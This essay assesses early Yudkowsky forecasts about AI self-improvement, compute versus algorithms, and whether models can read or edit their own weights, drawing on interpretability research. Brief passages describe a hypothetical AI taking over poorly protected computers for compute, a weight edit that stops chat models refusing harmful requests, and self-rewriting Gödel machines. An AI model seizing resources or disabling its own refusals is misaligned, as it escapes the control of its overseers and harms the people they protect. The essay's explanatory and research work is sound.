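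### A sense for code

Language models learned to program by training on code written by people. In 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI described Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from public websites. They tested it on 164 short problems, each with automatic tests. GPT-3 solved none of them. Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt at each problem, and 70.2% when it had a hundred attempts and only one needed to work. Reinforcement learning with tests narrows the gap between those two figures by making the model more likely to write programs that pass.

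Yudkowsky had hoped to give an AI a special sense for code. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) explained that this sense "doesn't write code. It sees code." It would take in a whole program at once, up to the limits of working memory, and notice features such as a missing check for an empty value. Yudkowsky suggested that one way to build it was to run each line on about a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, which would give a rough picture of what the line did. The rest of the mind would decide what to write.

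Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* objected that this sense would help only with the bookkeeping in programming, which computers already do well. It argued that the hard part is inventing concepts and understanding what the program is about, which would require general intelligence. Its example was "automatic programming", a branch of AI that tried to turn ordinary written specifications into software and disappeared in the 1980s. One of its former researchers thought it failed because it required machines to understand language, which would mean solving the whole problem of AI. The objection has held up well, since language models learned to follow written instructions and to program from much the same training.

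Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, made a related criticism in 2022 in the comments under the essay by Soares and Bensinger. He thought the idea of a codic cortex was behind much of MIRI's expectation that AI would be far better at programming than its general level suggested. He observed that the systems that actually wrote code were learning to do so in similar styles and with similar tools to people, without any new kind of perception. He therefore expected AI to reach human level in software at about the same time as in other work, and to speed up AI research over years. He also predicted that AI would do this research in a rather "dumb" way, by trying lots of things and taking small steps.

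Soares did not defend the codic cortex in his reply. He said that self-improvement was not central to his view and that he expected sudden jumps, like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees, for other reasons. He also said he would be surprised if coding assistants improved smoothly until they could program something as complex as Twitter without help. Results on SWE-bench since then support Christiano on this point, although the benchmark tests fixing one problem in an existing project, which is much easier than building Twitter.

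Language models do have a sense for code, which they learned. Attention relates each token in a file to all the earlier ones, which is fairly close to taking in the program at once. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside one of the company's models, Claude 3 Sonnet, that appeared when the model read many kinds of bugs in several programming languages. A learned sense would also have fit the early design. Yudkowsky (2000), answering a post called *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness*, said his method left open which layers of a mind programmers would write and which the AI would learn.

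This reply makes the idea of the sense defensible, but it gives little support to the forecast that the sense would let an AI outdo human programmers early on. Models got the sense from a vast amount of human code, and they gained a great deal of general ability along with it. Programming has since become one of their strongest skills, but a good part of the reason is that it comes with tests, which most other work lacks.

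LOGI also sets out stages in an AI's understanding of its own code. At the second stage, the AI can tell what two versions of a stack have in common when they store their items differently. (A stack is a list from which a program always removes the newest item first.) Yudkowsky noted that no AI in 2002 could work this out for itself. Language models can now explain it and convert one version into the other, but they learned to do so from programs and textbooks written by people.

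### What people had already written down

In his early plans, Yudkowsky gave little weight to the knowledge people had already recorded. Cyc, the project Douglas Lenat took up after Eurisko, was a good reason for this. Lenat had concluded that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so his team began typing in facts by hand, in a logical notation. The company behind Cyc now counts 25 million of these statements, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the future of AI from 2008, thought Cyc was promising, but Yudkowsky thought almost everything in it was bogus.

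He suggested testing a system by replacing every English word in it with a random label and seeing what it can still do. In LOGI's example, nobody can tell from a diagram of linked words whether the label G0025 used to mean "hamburger" or "chair". The paper also mentions that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary.

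Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which language models have far surpassed. But language models learn under almost exactly the conditions of his test, because they receive each token as an arbitrary number, with the names already scrambled. G0025 could mean nearly anything in a small diagram, but a trillion tokens provide enough context to identify it as the thing that people grill, put in a bun and order with fries. A model that learns this way can write a decent hamburger recipe, though people still argue about whether it knows what a hamburger is.

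Lenat's premise that AI needs a vast amount of knowledge held up better than his method of entering it by hand. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little information, or have it in the wrong form, but he still expected future AI's abilities to come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources". That prediction matched the next decade better than anything in the Plan or LOGI.

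In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human skill at the board game Go by playing only against itself. Yudkowsky later cited it as evidence that accumulated human knowledge matters little. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can generate as much experience as it needs. Most subjects lack these features. Even in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, DeepSeek started its reinforcement learning from a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

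## Was more computing power or better algorithms the cause?

Training on trillions of tokens takes an enormous amount of computing power, which Yudkowsky had not expected AI to need. He thought intelligence depended mostly on the right algorithms and that hardware was secondary. The fullest record of this view is *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the two men's 2008 blog posts debating takeoff and some later material. In 2008 Yudkowsky called better hardware "in some ways the least interesting factor" in a hard takeoff. In a 2013 passage highlighted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware". He added that he couldn't rule out a large agency running its AI project on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning, which is roughly what several companies later did.

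Yudkowsky thought extra hardware could matter a lot to an AI with a good enough algorithm, though he said he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. In his scenario, an AI that was already improving itself very slowly might rent a lot more computing power or take over badly protected computers on the internet. He guessed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make it improve ten times as fast. Each later improvement would also run on the larger machine, so it would be more likely to lead to another. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where adding more of the same metal can start a chain reaction.

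In LOGI, Yudkowsky had described a less dramatic version in which people pay for the hardware. A project that showed an important result might attract enough money to give its AI "hundreds of times as much computing power". This was a good forecast. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You calculated for the research group Epoch AI that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an annual rate, that is about ninety times as much money, and each dollar also buys more computing than in 2023. But Yudkowsky expected the working design to come before the big computer, whereas deep learning researchers often needed the big computer to find out whether their design worked.

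### A mind on a desktop computer

In a December 2008 comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted in the book, Yudkowsky wrote that he suspected one could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human's on a desktop computer of that time, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He was discussing the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had predicted in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had the growth of hardware about right but overestimated how much computing power a mind would need. He believed that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly and that the slowness of neurons must force it to use wasteful methods. He called his estimate "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it".

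In LOGI, Yudkowsky counted 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and put the limit on a neuron at 200 signals per second. If each signal is worth one arithmetic operation, the brain performs at most 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. A good desktop in 2008 had four processor cores, each running at 3 billion cycles per second and doing up to eight operations per cycle, for a total of about 10¹¹ operations per second. A good desktop in 1996 performed about 2 × 10⁸. So the estimate could require a design up to 200,000 times as efficient as the brain for the 2008 machine, and up to 100 million times for the 1996 one. Most neurons fire far below their limit, so the real gap is smaller, but still large.

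The table compares these machines with two jobs from earlier in this report: training Chinchilla, which took 5.9 × 10²³ operations, and running the 27-billion-weight model from Zhang and Li's experiment.

| | 1996 desktop | 2008 desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, at best | 2 × 10⁸ | 10¹¹ |
| Time to train Chinchilla | 93 million years | 190,000 years |
| Time to produce one token with the 27-billion-weight model | 4.5 minutes | half a second |

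Even the best gaming graphics card of 2008, which was nearly ten times as fast as the desktop's main processor, would have needed about 20,000 years to train Chinchilla.

This does not refute Yudkowsky's estimate, because he was talking about the computer needed to run a mind, and training is how developers produce one. The last row is the relevant comparison, but it leaves out memory. That would have been a serious problem, since the model's weights take up 54 gigabytes and a typical desktop in 2008 had about four gigabytes of memory. With enough memory, the desktop could have produced up to two tokens per second, a little slower than a person talks. In practice it would have been several times slower, because the processor would have spent most of its time waiting for weights to be read from memory.

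Zhang and Li's model solved about three-quarters of the mathematics problems they gave it, though it is not a human-level mind. So a 2008 desktop could have run a program far more capable than any that existed at the time. The estimate for 1996 looks much less plausible, because at four and a half minutes per token, a worked solution of 3,000 tokens would take more than nine days.

Nobody knows the smallest computer that could run a human-level mind, so the estimate remains untested. But it was little help in predicting how much computing power people would need to create such a mind. Yudkowsky expected people to understand intelligence and then design it, so he had no reason to allow for a long automatic search for the right weights, which turned out to need most of the compute in a model's development.

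### The case for compute

Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train in 2012. OpenAI reported 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020, more than 600,000 times as many. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as the previous model, GPT-2, but it had over a hundred times as many weights and was far more capable. This is about the closest historical example of changing only the scale, although OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on much more text.

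The best-known argument for compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation win in the end, and "by a large margin". In chess, researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. A similar approach succeeded in Go twenty years later, with learning added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

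This is much the same trap that gwern describes. Sutton thought researchers fell into it partly because they found it satisfying to build their own knowledge into a system. He concluded that they should build systems that can discover things instead of building in what people have already discovered.

Sutton's essay contains no measurements, and search and learning are themselves algorithms. It argues that researchers should look for algorithms that keep improving with more compute. That is still a strong argument against LOGI, in which people were supposed to work out what each part of the mind was for. It is a weaker argument against Yudkowsky's advice about "knowing what not to program", which Sutton could have endorsed.

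Hanson had been more accurate. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", which describes AlexNet well. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that anyone who believed Yudkowsky about algorithms would have been extremely surprised by what happened from 2012 to 2020.

### Measuring better algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes to get the same result. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI found that a network needed 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012 to match AlexNet at sorting photographs. They estimated that falling hardware prices would have made the same job only about 11 times cheaper over that period. So algorithms were improving quickly even in the years when compute seemed to be driving progress, but developers were increasing compute much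 faster still.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared the prediction errors of more than 200 language models with the compute used to train each. Their results imply that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5 times per year. They still concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to the models' improvement.

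Prediction error on a fixed text is a narrow measure, but most other tests are useful only briefly, because early models get almost nothing right on the hard ones and models soon get nearly everything right on the easy ones. Ho and another group of colleagues addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) by giving every model a capability score and every test a difficulty score, chosen to best fit all the published results together. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get half the marks. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that share tests with each. On this scale, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold per year.

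Suppose developers use four times as much compute each year, which matches the doubling every six months between 2012 and 2020, and algorithms become g times as efficient each year. The two gains multiply, so we divide the credit by comparing their logarithms. The share due to algorithms is ln g / (ln g + ln 4).

| Measurement | Efficiency gain per year | Share of progress due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
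| Hernandez and Brown, photographs, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 28% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.5 times | 40% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), many tests | 6 times | 56% |

The rising share doesn't prove that algorithmic progress has accelerated, because the three studies measure different things. The newest estimate also counts any gain that training compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. Some of that gain comes from better data, and a company may get better data by having a larger model write it. In that case, part of the "algorithmic" progress comes from the compute used for the larger model.

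### Anthropic's figures

The case for algorithms became much stronger in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that were among the most capable in the world when they were released.

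Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. If training runs had kept growing fourfold per year, a leading model in 2026 would have needed about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. Most of Anthropic's models used less than a twelfth of that. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, says that Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said some had used considerably less than 10²⁶.

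*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from McCandlish that the figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. This matters because a company could understate the compute it used by counting only pretraining. But the word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶. If he is right, compute may still have contributed a good deal to the performance of the best models.

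Kaplan also compared models whose pretraining was about equally good. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower, at 137 compared with 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. This supports the case for better algorithms because reinforcement learning is a change of method, but it also takes compute, and these scores don't separate the two effects.

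McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figures would put Anthropic at some disadvantage to its competitors. He also said that Anthropic now wanted regulation to start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, which would bring more of its own models under the rules. The proposal makes the disclosure more credible, because a company exaggerating its efficiency to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for a lower threshold.

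### Why the two are hard to separate

Many algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which each token uses only some of the network's weights. The design might help as much as having 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations, and four times the compute in a run of 10²⁵. A company that adopted it and then built much larger computers would measure a fourfold gain from the algorithm, but almost none of that gain would exist without the larger computers.

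In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important inventions from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, these inventions accounted for a factor of less than ten. From other published work, the researchers estimated that everything they hadn't tested would add less than another factor of ten, which left most of the gain unexplained.

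They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers largely replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew steadily with compute. When they extended this trend to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

This makes it hard to say how much of the progress came from the transformer. It was a modest improvement for someone with a small computer but a large one for a company with thousands of chips, which would have got much less from them without it. The factor of 6,930 is uncertain because it depends on a long extrapolation, but the basic pattern explains why measurements of algorithmic progress depend so much on the size of the models.

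The distortion is smaller over short periods. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would need 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones appear 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company trains another model with the new algorithms but only 10²⁵ operations. The old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that one, so the gain is 2.5 times. Most of the measured improvement remains because compute grew only threefold between the 2025 and 2026 models. Much less would remain over a decade in which compute grew by a factor of a million.

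There is also the compute that people use to find better algorithms in the first place. Researchers have to try their ideas, and a test at a useful size can need a lot of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is the amount of research labour, whether by people or AI, and K is the compute available for experiments. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress. Quadrupling the compute with the same labour multiplies the rate by about 1.9. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on the exact formula.

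A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how easy it is to overlook compute used for experiments. METR spent eleven weeks examining why Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. But this finding concerns the runs that produce models, and Tadepalli argues that growth in compute for experiments explains much of the change. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

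Josh You's spending figures fit Tadepalli's argument because Anthropic's compute bill was growing about fourfold per year while most of its models stayed under 10²⁶ operations. The bill also covers computers that serve customers, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on experiments. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### What is left of the old claim?

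The old claim was wrong as a forecast of how people would first build capable AI, because nobody did it with deep insight and modest hardware. Even 10²⁶ operations, the figure that made Anthropic's models look efficient, is about 200 million times what AlexNet used and would take the 2008 desktop about 32 million years.

The narrower claim that better algorithms can replace a great deal of hardware has much more support than it did in 2020. The best measurement then was a 44-fold efficiency gain over seven years in recognising photographs. A newer estimate, covering many kinds of test, is sixfold per year, and a leading company has built some of the world's best models with far less compute than outsiders thought necessary.

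How far this could go depends on whether the gains also apply to small computers. If the compute needed to match Chinchilla, a 2022 model, fell sixfold every year, the 2008 desktop could do the training in one year by about 2029. But a year of work on that desktop is only about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, close to AlexNet's scale, where Gundlach and colleagues found much slower progress. They put the total gain at less than a factor of 100 over eleven years. At that rate, the desktop could not do the training in a year until at least 2051.

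Better algorithms are also not quite what Yudkowsky meant by insight. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer without a theory of the mind to guide them. Still, that one invention seems to account for most of the measured gain in efficiency up to 2023. This looks closer to Yudkowsky's picture, in which a few ideas matter enormously, than to Hanson's 2011 view that new architectures deserved "only small credit" for AI's recent successes.

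## Can an AI read and edit its own weights?

A programmer can read the code that defines and trains a transformer in an afternoon. Under the early plans, an AI that could read its own code would have understood most of itself. In the Plan, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would be able to understand every part of its source code. In LOGI, he listed better introspection among an AI's probable advantages over humans, since "we can think thoughts about thoughts, but not thoughts about individual neurons".

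Language models have turned out to be in much the same position as humans. Most of what they have learned is stored in their weights. They can't read these weights while they run, and anyone who opens the file can understand very little of them.

### 600 lines and 124 million numbers

Karpathy (2022), a researcher who helped found OpenAI, published a training program called nanoGPT. It has two main files of about 300 lines each, one for the network and one for the training loop. In about four days on eight data-centre chips, it trains a network of 124 million weights that matches the smallest version of GPT-2. Karpathy later fit the whole method into 200 lines of Python in *microgpt*, writing, "Everything else is just efficiency." Julio, in *Demystifying AI*, counts 4,192 weights in the network that this shorter program trains.

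The small GPT-2 has 12 layers, and it represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. One matrix in each layer turns those 768 numbers into 3,072 others, so it has 768 × 3,072 = 2,359,296 weights. Here is what a corner of it might look like, with invented values:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.094 | −0.131 | 0.027 | 0.208 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.056 | 0.173 | −0.219 | 0.011 |
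| Neuron 3 | 0.142 | 0.038 | −0.087 | −0.165 |

Printed at 500 numbers per page, this matrix would fill about 4,700 pages and the whole network about 250,000. Zhang and Li's 27-billion-weight model would fill 54 million pages.

Length is only part of the problem. The self-optimizing compiler in the Plan was supposed to turn machine instructions back into commented source code. That is possible in principle because somebody wrote the program, and each part had a purpose before the compiler stripped out the names. A network has no original source code to recover, and even the order of its neurons is arbitrary. If we swap neurons 1 and 2 in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network gives exactly the same answers.

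Neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. A list of 768 numbers can represent only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can represent far more that are nearly at right angles and so interfere only a little. Superposition uses neurons efficiently but makes a network very hard to read one neuron at a time.

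The company that trains a model has the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a trained network as a dense web of connections "that no human can easily decipher". A model has no special access to its own weights either, because they are not among the tokens it receives as input. An agent with the right permissions can open the file that contains its weights, but 27 billion weights written as text would come to about 100 billion tokens. A model that took in a million tokens at a time would have to read them in 100,000 parts. In practice it would write a program to analyse the numbers, as a human researcher does.

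### Tracing a computation

Researchers have made more progress with activations, the temporary numbers a network calculates as it processes a text. They look for features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to something recognisable. One example is the pattern for bugs in code that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. They then look for circuits, the connections through which some features produce others.

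In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model took the intermediate step of identifying the state. But the researchers reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they were studying a more readable copy that only approximates the model. The essay *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called developers' ignorance of how their own AI works "essentially unprecedented in the history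 of technology".

A newer method looks for the concepts that a model is in a position to talk about. Anthropic's researchers describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They calculate how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect what the model goes on to say, and average this over a thousand prompts. For any activation they can then produce a ranked list of words:

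scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

- h is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at that layer.
- J is the matrix of average effects, which estimates what h will have turned into by the last layer.
- W is the model's own final matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
- norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one.

In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the list showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. In another test, the model silently chose a sport, and the list showed soccer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby.

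The researchers then split the model's representation of each concept into the part this method can express in words and the remainder. The part in words accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variation, and never more than 10% across activations in general. Yet when they replaced only that part with another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced only the remainder.

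This small share of the model's internal activity matters a lot for deliberate reasoning. With it suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with harder problems. The 10% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior the method explains, but it does suggest that most of a model's internal activity is in a form the model can't report. The researchers call the method imperfect. It finds only concepts whose names are a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

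### Can a model observe its own states?

Asking a model what it is thinking proves little, because it can imitate the descriptions of thinking in its training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gets around this problem by planting a thought. The experimenter finds the pattern of activations for a known concept and adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The experimenter also tells the model that someone may have injected a thought, and asks whether it notices one and what it is about.

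According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and less capable models did much worse. Nobody had trained them for the task. The low rate is still informative because random guessing would almost never produce the right concept.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and got a weaker result. The models could detect that something unusual had happened, but they couldn't reliably identify the concept and often named the wrong one. The 2026 study of reportable concepts suggests a possible reason. Injecting only the part of a concept that the model could put into words usually led it to name the concept correctly. Injecting only the rest seldom did, even at several times the strength.

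A model can also use information without representing it in a form it can report. In the same study, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When asked for the next word, it gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lists of concepts. "Adjective" did appear when the model was asked which part of speech came next.

LOGI has a useful standard for judging these results. Yudkowsky imagined an AI called Aisa that could sense when it was using one of its own rules of thumb, predict what the rule would do, and deliberately use it where it worked best. Present models can do a little of this sensing. They also have some control, since they can represent a concept, such as citrus fruits, when asked. But when told to ignore a concept, they represent it more often than if nobody had mentioned it, much as people do.

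All these experiments concern activations. I know of no comparable result for weights, and it is hard to see how there could be one without outside tools, because weights stay fixed while a model runs and the model has access only to their effects.

### Changing a single fact

Researchers can change weights directly without understanding most of them. The best-known method comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 altered individual facts in GPT-2's largest version. They treated one matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, stands for the subject, and multiplying it by the matrix W gives another list that carries what the model knows about that subject. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they first searched for a list v that would produce the answer "Rome". In simplified form, the edit is then:

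new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

If we multiply the new matrix by k, we get exactly v. A key at right angles to k gives the same result as before.

Suppose keys have only two numbers, and the Eiffel Tower's is (1, 0). The first column of W is (3, 1), which stands for Paris, and the edit replaces it with (1, 4), which stands for Rome. If the Louvre's key is (0.6, 0.8), its output also uses the first column, so it shifts by 0.6 times the same change, part of the way from Paris to Rome. The real method uses statistics about ordinary text to reduce such side effects, but it can't eliminate them.

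The same group later changed thousands of facts at once, but other researchers soon found limits. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often failed to update facts that followed from the new one. Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to which layer to edit, so even a successful edit is weak evidence that the editor understood the network. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that long series of edits made models forget earlier edits and eventually lose other abilities.

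Editing weights can also change a model's behavior. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction in the activations largely controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. When they edited the weights so that the model could no longer write to that direction, it mostly stopped refusing.

General ability is much harder to edit. An editor changing a fact about the Eiffel Tower knows which subject to look up and what the answer should be, but nobody knows the equivalent of v for "better at proofs". That ability also presumably depends on many matrices at once. Zhang and Li's self-editing model is a partial exception, but its gains in mathematics were very small.

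### Improvement without understanding

Gradient descent, the procedure behind nearly all training, changes every weight without anyone having to know what any of them does. For each weight w, the rule is:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as w increases. The step size η is small (0.0001 in one of Karpathy's scripts). The core of the training loop is only a few lines of code. The program measures the loss on a batch of text, works backwards through the network to calculate ∂L/∂w for all 124 million weights, and adjusts them all, then repeats this with more text.

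A network that gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens an equal chance would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. Karpathy's run ends at about 2.85. Training therefore raises the typical probability given to the right token from 1 in 50,257 to about 1 in 17, although the program contains no definition of a noun.

In LOGI, an AI with the deepest self-understanding could connect its concept of intelligence to its own thinking, and its thinking to its source code and stored data. It could then invent a new process that made it more intelligent. Gradient descent uses a much simpler connection, between a single error score and each weight, that is reliable only for small changes. But the training program can calculate this connection for every weight at once and repeat the process hundreds of thousands of times, which turned out to be enough to produce capable AI. Even a model that writes its own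 study material, as SEAL does, can leave it to gradient descent to change the weights.

People still needed understanding to invent the transformer and choose its training data. They had to understand its few hundred lines of code and the data, both of which AI systems can read as well as we can.

### Networks that are easier to read

Weights may be hard to understand partly because of how developers train networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything that a model didn't need for a particular task.

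One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit is small enough to draw in full. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end, where the model predicts the matching mark. A programmer would write something similar. VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools* reports that such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar pretraining loss.

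For a given size, sparser models are less capable, and Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will use the method to pretrain a leading model directly. They have also tried to build "bridges" that translate between a sparse model and an ordinary one, so that people could study the readable version instead of the original, but those results are preliminary.

There is some doubt about the small circuits too. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match what the full model computes. This can happen because the procedure looks for the smallest set of parts that does well on a narrow task, and the full model may do the task another way.

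Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried something closer to the old ambition in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They found that single weights in sparse models appear to have a meaning that holds across all the training text. A language model interpreted the weights through an automated process described in another version of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*. So an AI can already explain some individual weights, provided people have trained the network to make this easy.

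AI systems also help to read ordinary networks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in plain English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the pair is scored on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. The descriptions became more informative as the score improved, although the score doesn't directly reward making them informative to people.

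Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. These agents did better than agents using other methods, sometimes without seeing the model's training data. Such audits could help check whether a successor has kept its intended goals. But *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer. An agent that relied on them to redesign a network would therefore sometimes act on false information.

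### What would count as the old expectation coming true?

A demanding test would give an AI its own weights and forbid ordinary training. The AI would have to propose a change, explain why it should improve general ability, and predict roughly by how much. The change would have to work on new kinds of task. It should also improve the AI more than gradient descent could with the same compute, because otherwise there would be little reason to edit weights this way.

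Zhang and Li's model partly meets this standard because it wrote its own edits. But an automatic test selected the best ones, so it is hard to tell whether they came from understanding or from trial and error.

An easier test would let the AI use what it learned about its weights to plan the next training run. It might find that a model makes arithmetic mistakes because two circuits interfere, choose data or a network design to separate them, and let gradient descent set the weights. This seems likely to come first, because the AI would need to understand only the part that is going wrong. The AI's understanding of itself would then help it improve, though much less than Yudkowsky had planned for Elisson.

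## Which code do AI systems rewrite now?

An AI can read the code around its weights, and the code that trained them, far more easily than the weights. Both pieces of code are short, and language models program well. It is harder to tell whether a change to that code is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest solution, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement.

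### The Gödel machine

The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. It runs one program that does the actual job, such as controlling a robot, while another searches for proofs. It also stores a list of axioms, statements that a proof can take for granted. These describe what each hardware instruction does, the machine's own starting code, what earns a reward, what resources each action uses, and whatever the designers know about the environment.

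The machine tries to maximise its utility, u, which is the total reward it can expect between now and the end of its life. The proof searcher looks for a piece of code, which Schmidhuber called a switchprog, together with a proof of this statement:

u(run the switchprog now) > u(keep the present code)

When it finds one, the machine runs the switchprog, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

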